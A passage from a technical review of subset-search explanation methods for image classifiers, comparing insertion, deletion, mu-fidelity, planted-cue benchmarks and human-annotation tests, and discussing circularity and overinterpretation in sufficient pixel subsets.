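The PhaseWin experiments covered both labels for the 2,000 misclassified images per classifier. The table shows the insertion scores.

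| Classifier and label explained | Greedy selection | PhaseWin | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, wrong label | 0.684 | 0.642 | 0.413 | 0.404 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, true label | 0.483 | 0.429 | 0.199 | 0.145 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, wrong label | 0.483 | 0.426 | 0.254 | 0.237 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, true label | 0.275 | 0.219 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| ResNet-101, wrong label | 0.667 | 0.631 | 0.373 | 0.354 |
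| ResNet-101, true label | 0.436 | 0.387 | 0.146 | 0.110 |

Scores for the true label are lower partly because the insertion curve ends with the whole image, for which the classifier prefers another label. The highest point on the curve is more informative. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the true label's probability peaked at an average of 0.74 with greedy selection, 0.70 with PhaseWin and 0.45 with RISE. So there is usually a subset that strongly supports the right label, but random masks often fail to reveal it. In the tests with 64 regions, starting with TRACE raised the peak from 0.80 to 0.82.

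LIMA was first tested this way on 400 misclassified bird photographs. The probability of the true species peaked at 0.451 with LIMA and 0.249 with HSIC. The insertion score differed less, at 0.177 with LIMA and 0.145 with HSIC, an increase of 22% (the paper gives 18.4%). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested QuiltNet, a medical model, on 1,000 images of lung tissue that it had misclassified. The gap in peak probability was similar, with the right label reaching 0.69 with LIMA and 0.50 with HSIC. These figures are less impressive than they would be on ImageNet, because QuiltNet had only three labels to choose from.

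The shape of the regions also affects these results. For misclassified images on CLIP ViT-L/14, Chen and colleagues compared superpixels with regions from Segment Anything, a network that outlines whole objects and their parts. When they revealed at most a quarter of the image, the true label's score peaked at 0.64 with Segment Anything and 0.57 with superpixels. When they revealed all the regions in order, superpixels had the better insertion score, 0.48 compared with 0.42. They explain that Segment Anything's regions are more coherent but sometimes so large that they mix helpful and harmful parts.

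In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues described the regions that the search left out as the cause of the error. The extended version more cautiously treats the result as counterfactual evidence, showing how the prediction would change if part of the image were hidden. This is the better reading, since hiding any of several parts might correct the same mistake. Running the search for a third label, neither the true one nor the classifier's choice, would also help. If the search could raise "toaster" to 0.74 as easily as the true label, the result for the true label would be weak evidence about the photograph.

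TRACE's sets of ten regions corrected 94% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers about whether an object was in a picture, and 96% of those from another vision-language model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The choice of regions mattered, even though one might expect any nearly empty picture to change a wrong "yes" to "no". Two heatmap methods corrected only 68% to 73% of the answers, although a case counted as a success if any set along their orderings worked, including a single region.

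### Maximising the benchmark's own measure

All these comparisons can be criticised as circular. Gu and colleagues say in the 2025 PhaseWin paper that the aim is to maximise the area under the insertion curve, and in the TRACE paper they write that ordered subset search "directly optimizes the object that insertion and deletion replay".

For the combined score F, which adds the score of the chosen regions to one minus the score of the rest, the connection is exact. If all regions have the same size, averaging F over the steps of an ordering gives

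average of F = insertion score + 1 − deletion score.

For the dog photograph, selecting the regions in the order muzzle, ear, body, grass gives F values of 0.75, 1.52, 1.87 and 1.93. Their average, 1.52, equals the insertion score (0.71) plus 1 minus the deletion score (0.19). At each step, greedy selection therefore picks the region that makes the next term in the benchmark's sum largest. This doesn't guarantee the largest total, but it gives greedy selection a large advantage over methods that estimate each region's average effect from random masks.

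The benchmark also cannot detect whether the search has picked a meaningless quirk of the classifier. If no region of an image mattered, and the class probability varied by chance between masked images with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 50 masked images would still score about 0.72. Greedy selection would pick that image at its first step, and the benchmark would run the classifier on the same image and get 0.72 again. Real classifiers do respond to regions, but the highest scores in a search may still be partly due to luck. RISE and HSIC are less affected because they average over hundreds or thousands of masks. Scoring the chosen ordering with a different fill value would reveal some of this luck.

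The deletion scores of TRACE and CoPAIR are consistent with this objection. Their starting sets were chosen for sufficiency, and the insertion score, which measures sufficiency, usually improved while the deletion score, which measures necessity, worsened. If a higher insertion score meant a more faithful explanation in general, one would expect the two scores to improve together more often.

Circularity affects only some of the comparisons. Greedy selection, PhaseWin and TRACE all maximise scores of the same family, so the benchmark is a fair test of which one searches best and how much computation each needs. The comparison with HSIC is harder to interpret because HSIC is designed to estimate each region's average influence. The scores of 0.824 for greedy selection and 0.676 for HSIC show that greedy selection finds an ordering that restores the prediction sooner, but HSIC's estimates of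 average influence could still be accurate.

### μ-fidelity, a measure the search does not maximise

μ-fidelity tests the numbers an explanation assigns to regions. It hides random sets of regions, measures how far the class score drops for each set, and calculates the correlation between these drops and the total importance of the hidden regions. A subset search does not maximise this correlation directly, and its large lead disappears.

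| Method | Gu and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Gu and colleagues, CLIP ResNet-101 | Chen and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Chen and colleagues, CLIP ResNet-101 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection or LIMA | 0.174 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.420 |
| HSIC | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.323 | 0.437 | 0.581 |
| RISE | 0.151 | 0.173 | 0.324 | 0.336 | 0.383 |
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.101 | 0.365 | 0.456 |

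In the PhaseWin experiments on CLIP ViT-L/14, the plain gradient scored 0.188 and greedy selection 0.174, although greedy selection's insertion score was almost twice as high. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on the same network, where LIMA did far better than the plain gradient, but on the ordinary ResNet-101 LIMA did worse than HSIC and the plain gradient.

These results weaken the case that subset search is more faithful in general, but they don't show that gradients are better. Most of the differences in the PhaseWin experiments are small, and the two papers report conflicting results for the same methods on the same networks. μ-fidelity also suits methods that assign each region a separate effect, because it adds up the importance of the hidden regions and so cannot represent interactions between regions, such as the ear and muzzle. Chen and colleagues similarly caution that a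 network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs.

A search also produces an order of regions, which must be converted into importance values before μ-fidelity can be calculated. For the dog photograph, with the order muzzle, ear, body, grass and importance values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, hiding each of the six pairs of regions gives a correlation of 0.70. If the muzzle has importance 10 instead of 4, the correlation falls to 0.51, although the order and therefore the insertion and deletion scores stay the same. Chen and colleagues base the gaps between these values on measured changes in the score. On CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised LIMA's μ-fidelity from 0.321 with equal gaps to 0.333.

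Using finer regions can also improve some measures while worsening others. On ImageBind, another model that matches images with text, Chen and colleagues increased the number of superpixels from 49 to 77. The insertion score improved from 0.746 to 0.753 and the deletion score from 0.128 to 0.122, but μ-fidelity fell from 0.355 to 0.341.

### The reply to the circularity objection

Defenders of subset search reply that the score is itself an experiment on the classifier. In the TRACE paper, Gu and colleagues argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough, and that researchers should test an explanation by changing the image and measuring the response. If an explanation is supposed to identify regions that restore the prediction, searching for those regions is the direct way to find one. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the faithfulness of an explanation should be assessed with objective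 measures rather than by people.

In one example, a photograph of a clownfish, HSIC's heatmap seemed to locate the fish better than LIMA's did, but the model, LanguageBind, showed no positive response as the highlighted parts appeared. LIMA selected the fish along with some of the surrounding background, and the model then recognised it. A person would probably have preferred HSIC's explanation, even though the regions it highlighted were not enough for the model to recognise the fish.

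This reply is convincing for claims about sufficiency. The classifier really does give the chosen regions their score, however the search found them.

The reply is less convincing when the claim is that the classifier relied on those regions in the original photograph. A search returns the best set it finds, but the classifier may have used evidence from several sets at once, and a high insertion score cannot show whether it did.

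## Comparison with planted cues and human annotations

Insertion and deletion scores can't show which regions a classifier relied on in the complete photograph, so researchers have also tested explanations in two other ways. Some build data with a planted cue that the classifier must use, then check whether explanations find it. Others compare the chosen regions with those people have marked in ordinary photographs. Planted cues give clearer evidence, but the two main studies that used them did not test subset search on images.

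### Birds built from known parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each species has its own combination of versions of these parts. The species use only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, so fewer than five parts can be enough to identify a species, and Hesse and colleagues know every set that is enough.

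They can also redraw the same bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a black patch. Half of the training images had a random number of parts removed, so the classifiers were also trained on incomplete birds. This largely eliminates the missingness bias that affects tests on photographs.

To compare different kinds of explanation, each one was converted into a list of important parts, using the threshold that best balanced finding relevant parts against leaving out irrelevant ones. The table shows four scores for LIME and RISE, where 1 is best. The first is the list's overlap with the closest set of parts known to be sufficient. The second is how often the label stays the same when only the listed parts remain, and the third is how often it changes when they are removed. The fourth is higher when the list leaves out parts and background objects that hardly affect the classifier.

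| Network and method | Sufficient parts found | Label survives | Label changes | Irrelevant items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LIME | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

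LIME did better than RISE on every measure. Hesse and colleagues suggest that RISE's coarse maps locate small parts poorly. The average rank correlation between RISE's importance values and the effect of removing each part was only 0.12 for ResNet-50, 0.46 for VGG16 and 0.58 for ViT-B/16. There is no correlation for LIME because Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a plain list of regions.

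Knowing the sufficient sets does not show which one a classifier uses. Suppose a species can be identified from the tail alone or from the beak and wings together. An explanation that names either set is scored as fully correct, even if the classifier uses only the other.

The study covers 24 combinations of network and explanation method, but none of the methods searches over subsets of parts. Subset search would be easy to test, because five parts have only 32 subsets and one could find the best set of each size exactly. A search for sufficient parts would do well on label survival almost by design, so its overlap with known sets and its score for irrelevant items would be more informative.

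### Artefacts that a classifier has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted cues in real photographs of two similar bird species. (This is a different group from the one that removed segments from bedroom scenes.) They first assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blurred border or a stripe of noise, to every image with one of the two labels. A classifier could then do better than chance only by using the artefact.

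Random labels are important here. In an earlier test, other researchers paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and assumed that the network would use the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone, so it was unclear which cue an explanation should have found.

Of their 100 classifiers, 70 were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all the importance in an explanation should then fall where the artefact can appear, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. When that area covered 40% of the image, a map with random values would put 40% of the importance there. The best method, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put 69% there on average. The others, including LIME and Grad-CAM, did worse than SHAP.

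They also varied how much the original labels still counted. Suppose each image keeps its label with probability r, so that the bird alone allows an accuracy of at most r. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value of the artefact is then at least

½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = 0.75 − r/2.

The first bracket is what the artefact adds to guessing, and the second is what it adds once the bird is visible. The bird and the artefact together add 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 80% when r is 0.7. Only SHAP on watermarks clearly followed this pattern for both classes. SHAP did not follow it for the other artefacts, although it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

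The methods also had more trouble with a missing watermark than with a visible one. Subset search would probably have the same difficulty. If a classifier gives a label whenever the watermark is absent, a blank image may get that label with high confidence, and no set of visible regions can show that the absence is the reason.

Fixing k can also force the method to select irrelevant regions. If k is five and the watermark fits inside one region, at least four of the selected regions are irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring precision, the share of selected features that are important, and recall, the share of important features that are selected. Both measures would suit subset explanations, but Zhou and colleagues used them only for text.

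In that text experiment, a trained selector chose words from beer reviews and a second network predicted the label from those words, much as in L2X. When only the choice between "a" and "the" revealed the label, the selectors nearly always picked those words. In a harder version, the articles revealed the label in only one half of each review. The selectors still picked almost only articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and missed some from the informative half. A selection can therefore be enough for a correct prediction and still mislead a reader about which inputs mattered.

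Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test any explanation method before using it, by training a model on a known cue and checking that the method finds it. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic tests for the same purpose, though it notes that they may seem primitive compared with real images and networks.

### A patch that should not matter

In the closest test of a subset method, Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto ImageNet photographs where they did not change the classifier's label. They tested ReX, which searches for a very small set of pixels that keeps the label. To compare it with other tools, they added pixels in the order each tool ranked them until the label returned.

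On ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME, 88% for RISE and 85% for Grad-CAM. Randomly chosen pixels would also mostly lie outside the patch, since it covers only part of the image. Kernel SHAP's sets covered two-thirds of the image, so they can't have been very selective, yet 92% of their pixels lay outside the patch. ReX did only five percentage points better. Avoiding a featureless patch is also easier than finding the cue that a classifier uses.

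### The pointing game on an object detector

The pointing game is the simplest way to compare an importance map with human annotations on ordinary photographs. It counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside the object's box or outline, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The energy version measures the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the box or outline.

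Gu and colleagues used both measures on Grounding DINO, with photographs from MS COCO in which it had found the object correctly.

| Method | Pointing game | Energy version |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection, 50 regions | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| HSIC | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Greedy selection's top region was almost always on the object, but only a fifth of the map's importance was on the object. The pointing game scores only the map's highest point, whereas the greedy search ranks every region. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024), which introduced this search for detectors, turns the ranking into a map by giving the first region a starting value. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of the change in score when the later region was added. Background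 regions therefore get values too, and there are usually many more of them than object regions.

Suppose an image has 50 equal regions and the object fills five of them, with values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 4. If the other 45 regions average 0.35, they add up to 15.75, and the energy score is 4/19.75, or 0.20. The score looks poor even though the search ranked all five object regions above the others.

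The size of the object also limits the energy score. A uniform map would get a score equal to the object's share of the image, which is small for many objects in everyday scenes. Grad-CAM's highest point missed the object in 83% of cases, but its energy score was only 0.06 below that of greedy selection.

These results don't carry over to classifiers. A detector reports what an object is and where it is, and the search uses the object's box as part of its target, so regions that restore the detection are likely to lie on or near the object. A classifier's score for "boat" contains no location, and water alone might raise it.

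*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* reports that LIMA scored 0.82 on the pointing game and 0.55 on the energy version when explaining a classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on ImageNet photographs. The lower pointing score fits the idea that a classifier depends less on the object's exact location, but the photographs and search settings also differ.

### Overlap with outlines and human importance maps

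Outlines drawn by people allow a stricter comparison than boxes, which include some background. Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each explanation lay inside such outlines on the VOC2012 and ECSSD datasets. The figures below are for ResNet-50.

| Method | Image covered, VOC2012 | Inside outline, VOC2012 | Image covered, ECSSD | Inside outline, ECSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 64% | 4% | 62% |
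| Grad-CAM | 8% | 32% | 8% | 67% |
| LIME | 11% | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| RISE | 13% | 29% | 12% | 55% |
| Kernel SHAP | 77% | 16% | 73% | 24% |

ReX had twice the overlap of the next-best method on VOC2012, but Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX on ECSSD. ReX's small sets have an advantage, because a set larger than the object can't fit inside the object's outline. On a vision transformer, ReX's sets grew to 22% of the image on VOC2012, and 55% of their pixels lay inside the outline.

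Kelly and colleagues write that ReX's sets almost always lie inside a human outline or overlap it. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a set that only touches the outline counts as overlapping it. On ResNet-50, an average of more than a third of each set's pixels fell outside the outline. For brain scans, *3D ReX* (2025) cites Uzunova and colleagues' observation that ReX's explanations coincide well with a human outline of the tumour. But a good match does not prove that the classifier used the tumour, since other parts of such scans can also predict the tumour's type.

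The online game ClickMe records which parts of a photograph people consider most useful for recognising the object in it, whereas an outline only marks where the object is. Players brush over these parts while a network tries to name the object from what they have revealed. Combining the choices of several players gives a human importance map.

Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared human importance maps with those of 84 networks. The most accurate networks agreed less with people than some less accurate ones did. The networks' maps came from gradients, so these results do not show how well regions chosen by a subset search would match the human maps.

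### What a mismatch can mean

If a search picks the water around a boat, it may have found a quirk of masked images while the classifier uses the hull, or the classifier may in fact use the water. The annotation can also be too narrow, since an outline of the boat leaves out the wake, which could be a reasonable clue.

Researchers sometimes assume one of these interpretations without testing it. On rare object classes, the search method for detectors had a lower energy score than a gradient-based method (0.18 versus 0.21). *Visual Precision Search* attributes this mainly to the detector, which had little training on those classes and may have responded to other regions. This is plausible, but a fault in the search's map could produce the same score.

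A match with a human annotation is also ambiguous, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and a method that always highlighted the centre would often agree. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with people is evidence only that an explanation is plausible, because a model can reach the same answer as a person for different reasons.

Changing one part of the comparison at a time can help show where a difference in scores comes from. On the larger transformer ViT-L/16, LIMA scored 0.83 on the pointing game and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, scored 0.49. The network and photographs were the same, so the difference must come from the explanation methods.

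Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on several networks, keeping its settings and random seed the same. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the sets of regions it selected were around the upper part of the shell, but the set for ResNet-152 was somewhere else entirely. The networks' responses caused this difference, although each network might also have given the same classification from the regions selected for the others.

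Neither comparison shows which regions the classifier used in the complete photograph. Finding out requires changing the photograph, for example by moving the boat onto a different background and checking whether the classifier still gives it the same label.

### Training classifiers to use the marked regions

Two studies from 2026 try to change the classifier so that its selected regions become more acceptable. *Where Not to Learn* uses object outlines during training. Every ten training steps, it runs LIMA on images that the classifier labels correctly with more than 75% confidence, selecting up to ten of 50 regions in each image. It then penalizes only regions outside the outline. If the first selected region is outside, a penalty lowers the score that this region gets by itself. A second penalty applies to any later outside region that raises the score.

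The table shows accuracy and LIMA's pointing score, averaged over three training runs. The "best control" is the better of two methods that use the same outlines only to remove or swap backgrounds in the training images.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalties | Accuracy, best control | Pointing score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 0.46, 0.47 |
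| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 0.45, 0.56 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 0.76, 0.82 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 0.87, 0.88 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.86, 0.88 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but the best control matched or beat the penalties in three of them. These three include the largest gain, on ResNet-101 with Saliency-Bench, so the outlines were useful there even without explanations. Most changes in the pointing score are small compared with the variation between runs.

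The clearest improvement in location, again on ResNet-101 with Saliency-Bench, also appeared with explanation methods not used in training. RISE's pointing score rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and Grad-CAM's from 0.38 to 0.49, so the network probably had not merely adapted to LIMA. However, the penalties act on masked images, so a network could learn to give low scores to isolated pieces of background while still using the background in complete photographs. *Where Not to Learn* also cautions that overlap with the outlines does not prove what the network relies on.

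*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* uses no human annotations. It runs LIMA on an image, then flips or otherwise transforms the image and trains the network so that the corresponding regions are selected at each step of the search. The final set must also reach nearly the same confidence threshold, plus a small margin.

The loss of accuracy was small. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, ViT-B/16 fell from 93.6% to 93.3% and ViT-L/16 from 92.2% to 91.9%. On the full ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost 0.12 percentage points and ConvNeXt-B lost 0.30. ViT-B/16 gained 1.14 points over the original network, but ordinary fine-tuning alone gained 0.71. The preprint still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to verify the name of a metric, so its figures may change.

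Stability measures how well the selected regions overlap before and after an image is mirrored, with 1 being a perfect match. On ViT-B/16, it rose from 0.14 to 0.27, so even after training, mirroring an image often changed the selection substantially. The paper treats this as a sign that the classifier's evidence shifts, but the same result could occur if the search were choosing between several almost equally good sets of regions.

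LIMA's pointing score on ViT-B/16 rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and its energy score from 0.55 to 0.68, although training never used object locations. Grad-ECLIP's pointing score fell from 0.87 to 0.86, and its energy score rose only from 0.74 to 0.75. So on this network, most of the improvement appeared only with the search method used in training. Grad-ECLIP improved more on ViT-L/16, where its pointing score rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and its energy score from 0.45 to 0.51.

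## Subsets that classifiers accept and people cannot recognise

Even a badly placed superpixel usually shows something recognisable, such as water or grass. If a search can choose single pixels instead, it often returns scattered dots that are enough for a classifier to assign a label with near certainty, but that a person can't recognise. Because the search can choose so freely, it may also find sets that the classifier did not rely on when it labelled the whole photograph.

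### Sufficient input subsets

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small set of pixels that keeps the probability of a class at or above a threshold τ when all the other pixels are hidden. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, find such sets by backward selection, which works in the opposite direction to greedy selection:

1. Start with the whole image. Try hiding each visible pixel, and permanently hide the one whose loss lowers the probability least.
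2. Repeat until no pixel is visible, and record the order.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

The fill value is the dataset's mean. Step 2 continues after the probability first drops below τ, because the probability can rise back above τ with even fewer pixels visible.

On the dog photograph, backward selection hides the grass first, then the body, the ear and finally the muzzle. With τ = 0.8, it restores the muzzle, which scores 0.12 alone, then the ear, which raises the score to 0.85, and stops. This is the best pair, which greedy selection never scores. Carter and colleagues argue that backward selection handles interactions better because it always tests a feature together with all the others that remain. It can still miss the best subset, since for k = 1 it would return the muzzle (0.12) instead of the body (0.30).

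Hiding any single pixel of the resulting set brings the probability below τ, although a quite different set might be smaller.

Backward selection takes about n²/2 queries for n pixels, which is about 525,000 for a 32 by 32 image and 4 billion for a 299 by 299 one. For large images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of hiding each pixel, and hides 100 pixels at a time. This takes about 900 gradient computations per image and requires access to the network's internals. The sets are still guaranteed to reach τ, because the program checks them on the classifier, but they may be larger than those from the full search.

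### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

The 2020 study tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "ship". Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of each image's pixels (about 51) that backward selection hid last.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
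| Whole | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The networks were almost as accurate on the chosen pixels as on whole images, and slightly more confident on average. The similar accuracy follows from the method, which keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's prediction, whether right or wrong. With τ = 0.99, the average set was surprisingly small, covering 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 pixels.

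Four volunteers tried to classify 100 of these images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on whole images. There were only four volunteers, but the gap between their accuracy and the networks' is far too large to come from variation between volunteers. The search had chosen the pixels to suit the networks, though neither the networks nor the volunteers had trained on masked images.

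Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no features meaningful to people. They also found it in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average 9% of an image to give its label a probability of 90%. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, the subset for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and table, and the subsets for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. No volunteers tried to classify the ImageNet subsets, so the claim that they look like nonsense is the researchers' judgement.

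The position of the selected pixels is less informative than their number. The ImageNet sets clustered near the edges of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues interpret as reliance on the background. But the gradient version of the search also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the full search produced different patterns. For ResNet20, even the full search initially selected many pixels along the bottom edge. When the researchers made it break ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

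### What retraining on the subsets shows

Classifiers can be confidently wrong about strange images, so Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets merely reflected quirks of one network. They trained new networks on the chosen 5% of each training image and tested them on the chosen 5% of each test image. A new network starts from different random values, so it should not share the first one's quirks. The new networks were 92.5% to 95.0% accurate, so the subsets contain patterns that also predict the class of unseen images.

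The networks trained on random pixels are the clearest evidence that small subsets of pixels contain real signals. Random positions carry no information about the class, yet these networks were right about half the time, five times the rate expected from guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy when trained on a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 71.4% for a chosen 10%. A tenth of a 299 by 299 photograph has about as many pixels as a 95 by 95 thumbnail, which makes this accuracy less surprising.

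The result for chosen pixels is harder to interpret because the first classifier's prediction determined the choice. The pixels' positions could therefore encode the label, as they can in L2X, and a new network could easily detect which pixels the search had kept because all the others had the same fill value.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on subsets that a different type of network had chosen. They treat the new networks' high accuracy as evidence that the signals do not depend on the architecture, but the figures also support the objection.

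| Subsets chosen by | New network | Accuracy on subsets | Same architecture on whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |

The new network's accuracy matches that of the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20 was more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose than with whole images. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if an explanation depends only on the image, the selected features cannot give an ideal predictor more information about the class than the whole image does, so extra information can't explain the improvement. The improvement probably occurred because ResNet18 did part of the classification when it chose the pixels, and ResNet20 learned to infer ResNet18's prediction from that choice.

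Poor transfer without retraining supports the same conclusion. One ResNet18 network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on whole images from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. This could be partly because the second network was not used to seeing subsets. But it would probably have done better if the subsets mainly contained signals that all such networks learn from photographs.

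The subsets therefore convey the first classifier's prediction, but it is unclear whether they do so through the pixels' positions, their colours or both. A direct test would be to paint all the chosen pixels white and train a network on the resulting patterns, but Carter and colleagues report no such test. If the network could still predict the class, the positions would contain information about it. Otherwise, the colours of the chosen pixels might indicate the class, for instance if the search kept blue pixels for "airplane".

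Unlike L2X, backward selection has no training that would reward a code, so any code in its subsets would be a by-product.

### Whether the classifier used these pixels

A network may rely little on a feature even if that feature helps predict the correct label. For *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached nearly 90%, largely by detecting the loose end of a short line. But when the researchers added distracting short lines, the second network failed and ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 probably did not depend much on that local cue.

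A search over single pixels can also find sets of pixels that a classifier confidently gives a label unrelated to the photograph. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) paired four random ImageNet photographs with each of five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For each of the 20 pairs, the gradient version of the SIS search found a set that gave more than 90% confidence in the label. The paper compares this to an adversarial attack and concludes that a sufficient set does not necessarily show which pixels the classifier used.

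Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the subsets leave the visible pixels unchanged. However, the search still chooses which 90% or more of the image to replace with the fill value, and there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. Four photographs are a small sample, but they show that a search for the predicted label needs to be compared with searches for unrelated labels.

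### ReX and the comparison of 15 networks

ReX searches for small sets of pixels without using gradients. It estimates each pixel's responsibility, a measure of how much the pixel contributes to the label, as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four parts and run the classifier with every combination of parts visible.
2. Distribute responsibility over the parts according to which combinations keep the label.
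3. Divide the parts in the successful combinations further and test them in the same way.
4. Repeat the process from new random divisions, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a map.
5. Start with every pixel hidden and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original label comes first again.

According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), when the number of divisions is fixed, the number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. For backward selection, it grows with the square of the number of pixels.

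In a 2025 comparison of 15 networks, Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 500 of which had known labels. The table covers eight of the networks and the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Network | Average set, share of image | When correct | When wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (first version) | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
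| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT Huge (first version) | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 88.2% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% | 80.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 81.4% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. The accuracy figures don't support this, because the networks with the smallest sets were among the most accurate on photographs outside the training data. Small sets could also mean that these networks are less affected by a mostly blank image, a possibility raised in the discussion of missingness bias.

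The pixel sets of different networks overlapped little. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Among pairs of the best networks from each of the five types, the average coefficient ranged from 0.14, for EVA Giant and Inception V4, to 0.30, for a ConvNeXt network and ViT Large.

The difference in size partly explains the low values. EVA Giant's sets averaged 5% of the image and Inception V4's averaged 22%. Their coefficient would be only about 0.38 if the smaller set always lay inside the larger one, and about 0.08 if sets of these sizes were chosen at random. The observed 0.14 is much closer to the random value than to the maximum. Some of the disagreement may come from ReX choosing one of several good sets, and running it repeatedly on one network with different random seeds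 would measure how much.

Two classifiers can also give different labels when their sets are similar. For a photograph of a home theatre, the sets for a ConvNeXt network and EVA Giant were similar in size and in almost the same place, but ConvNeXt labelled the image "television" and EVA Giant labelled it "home theater".

### Keeping the label and keeping the probability

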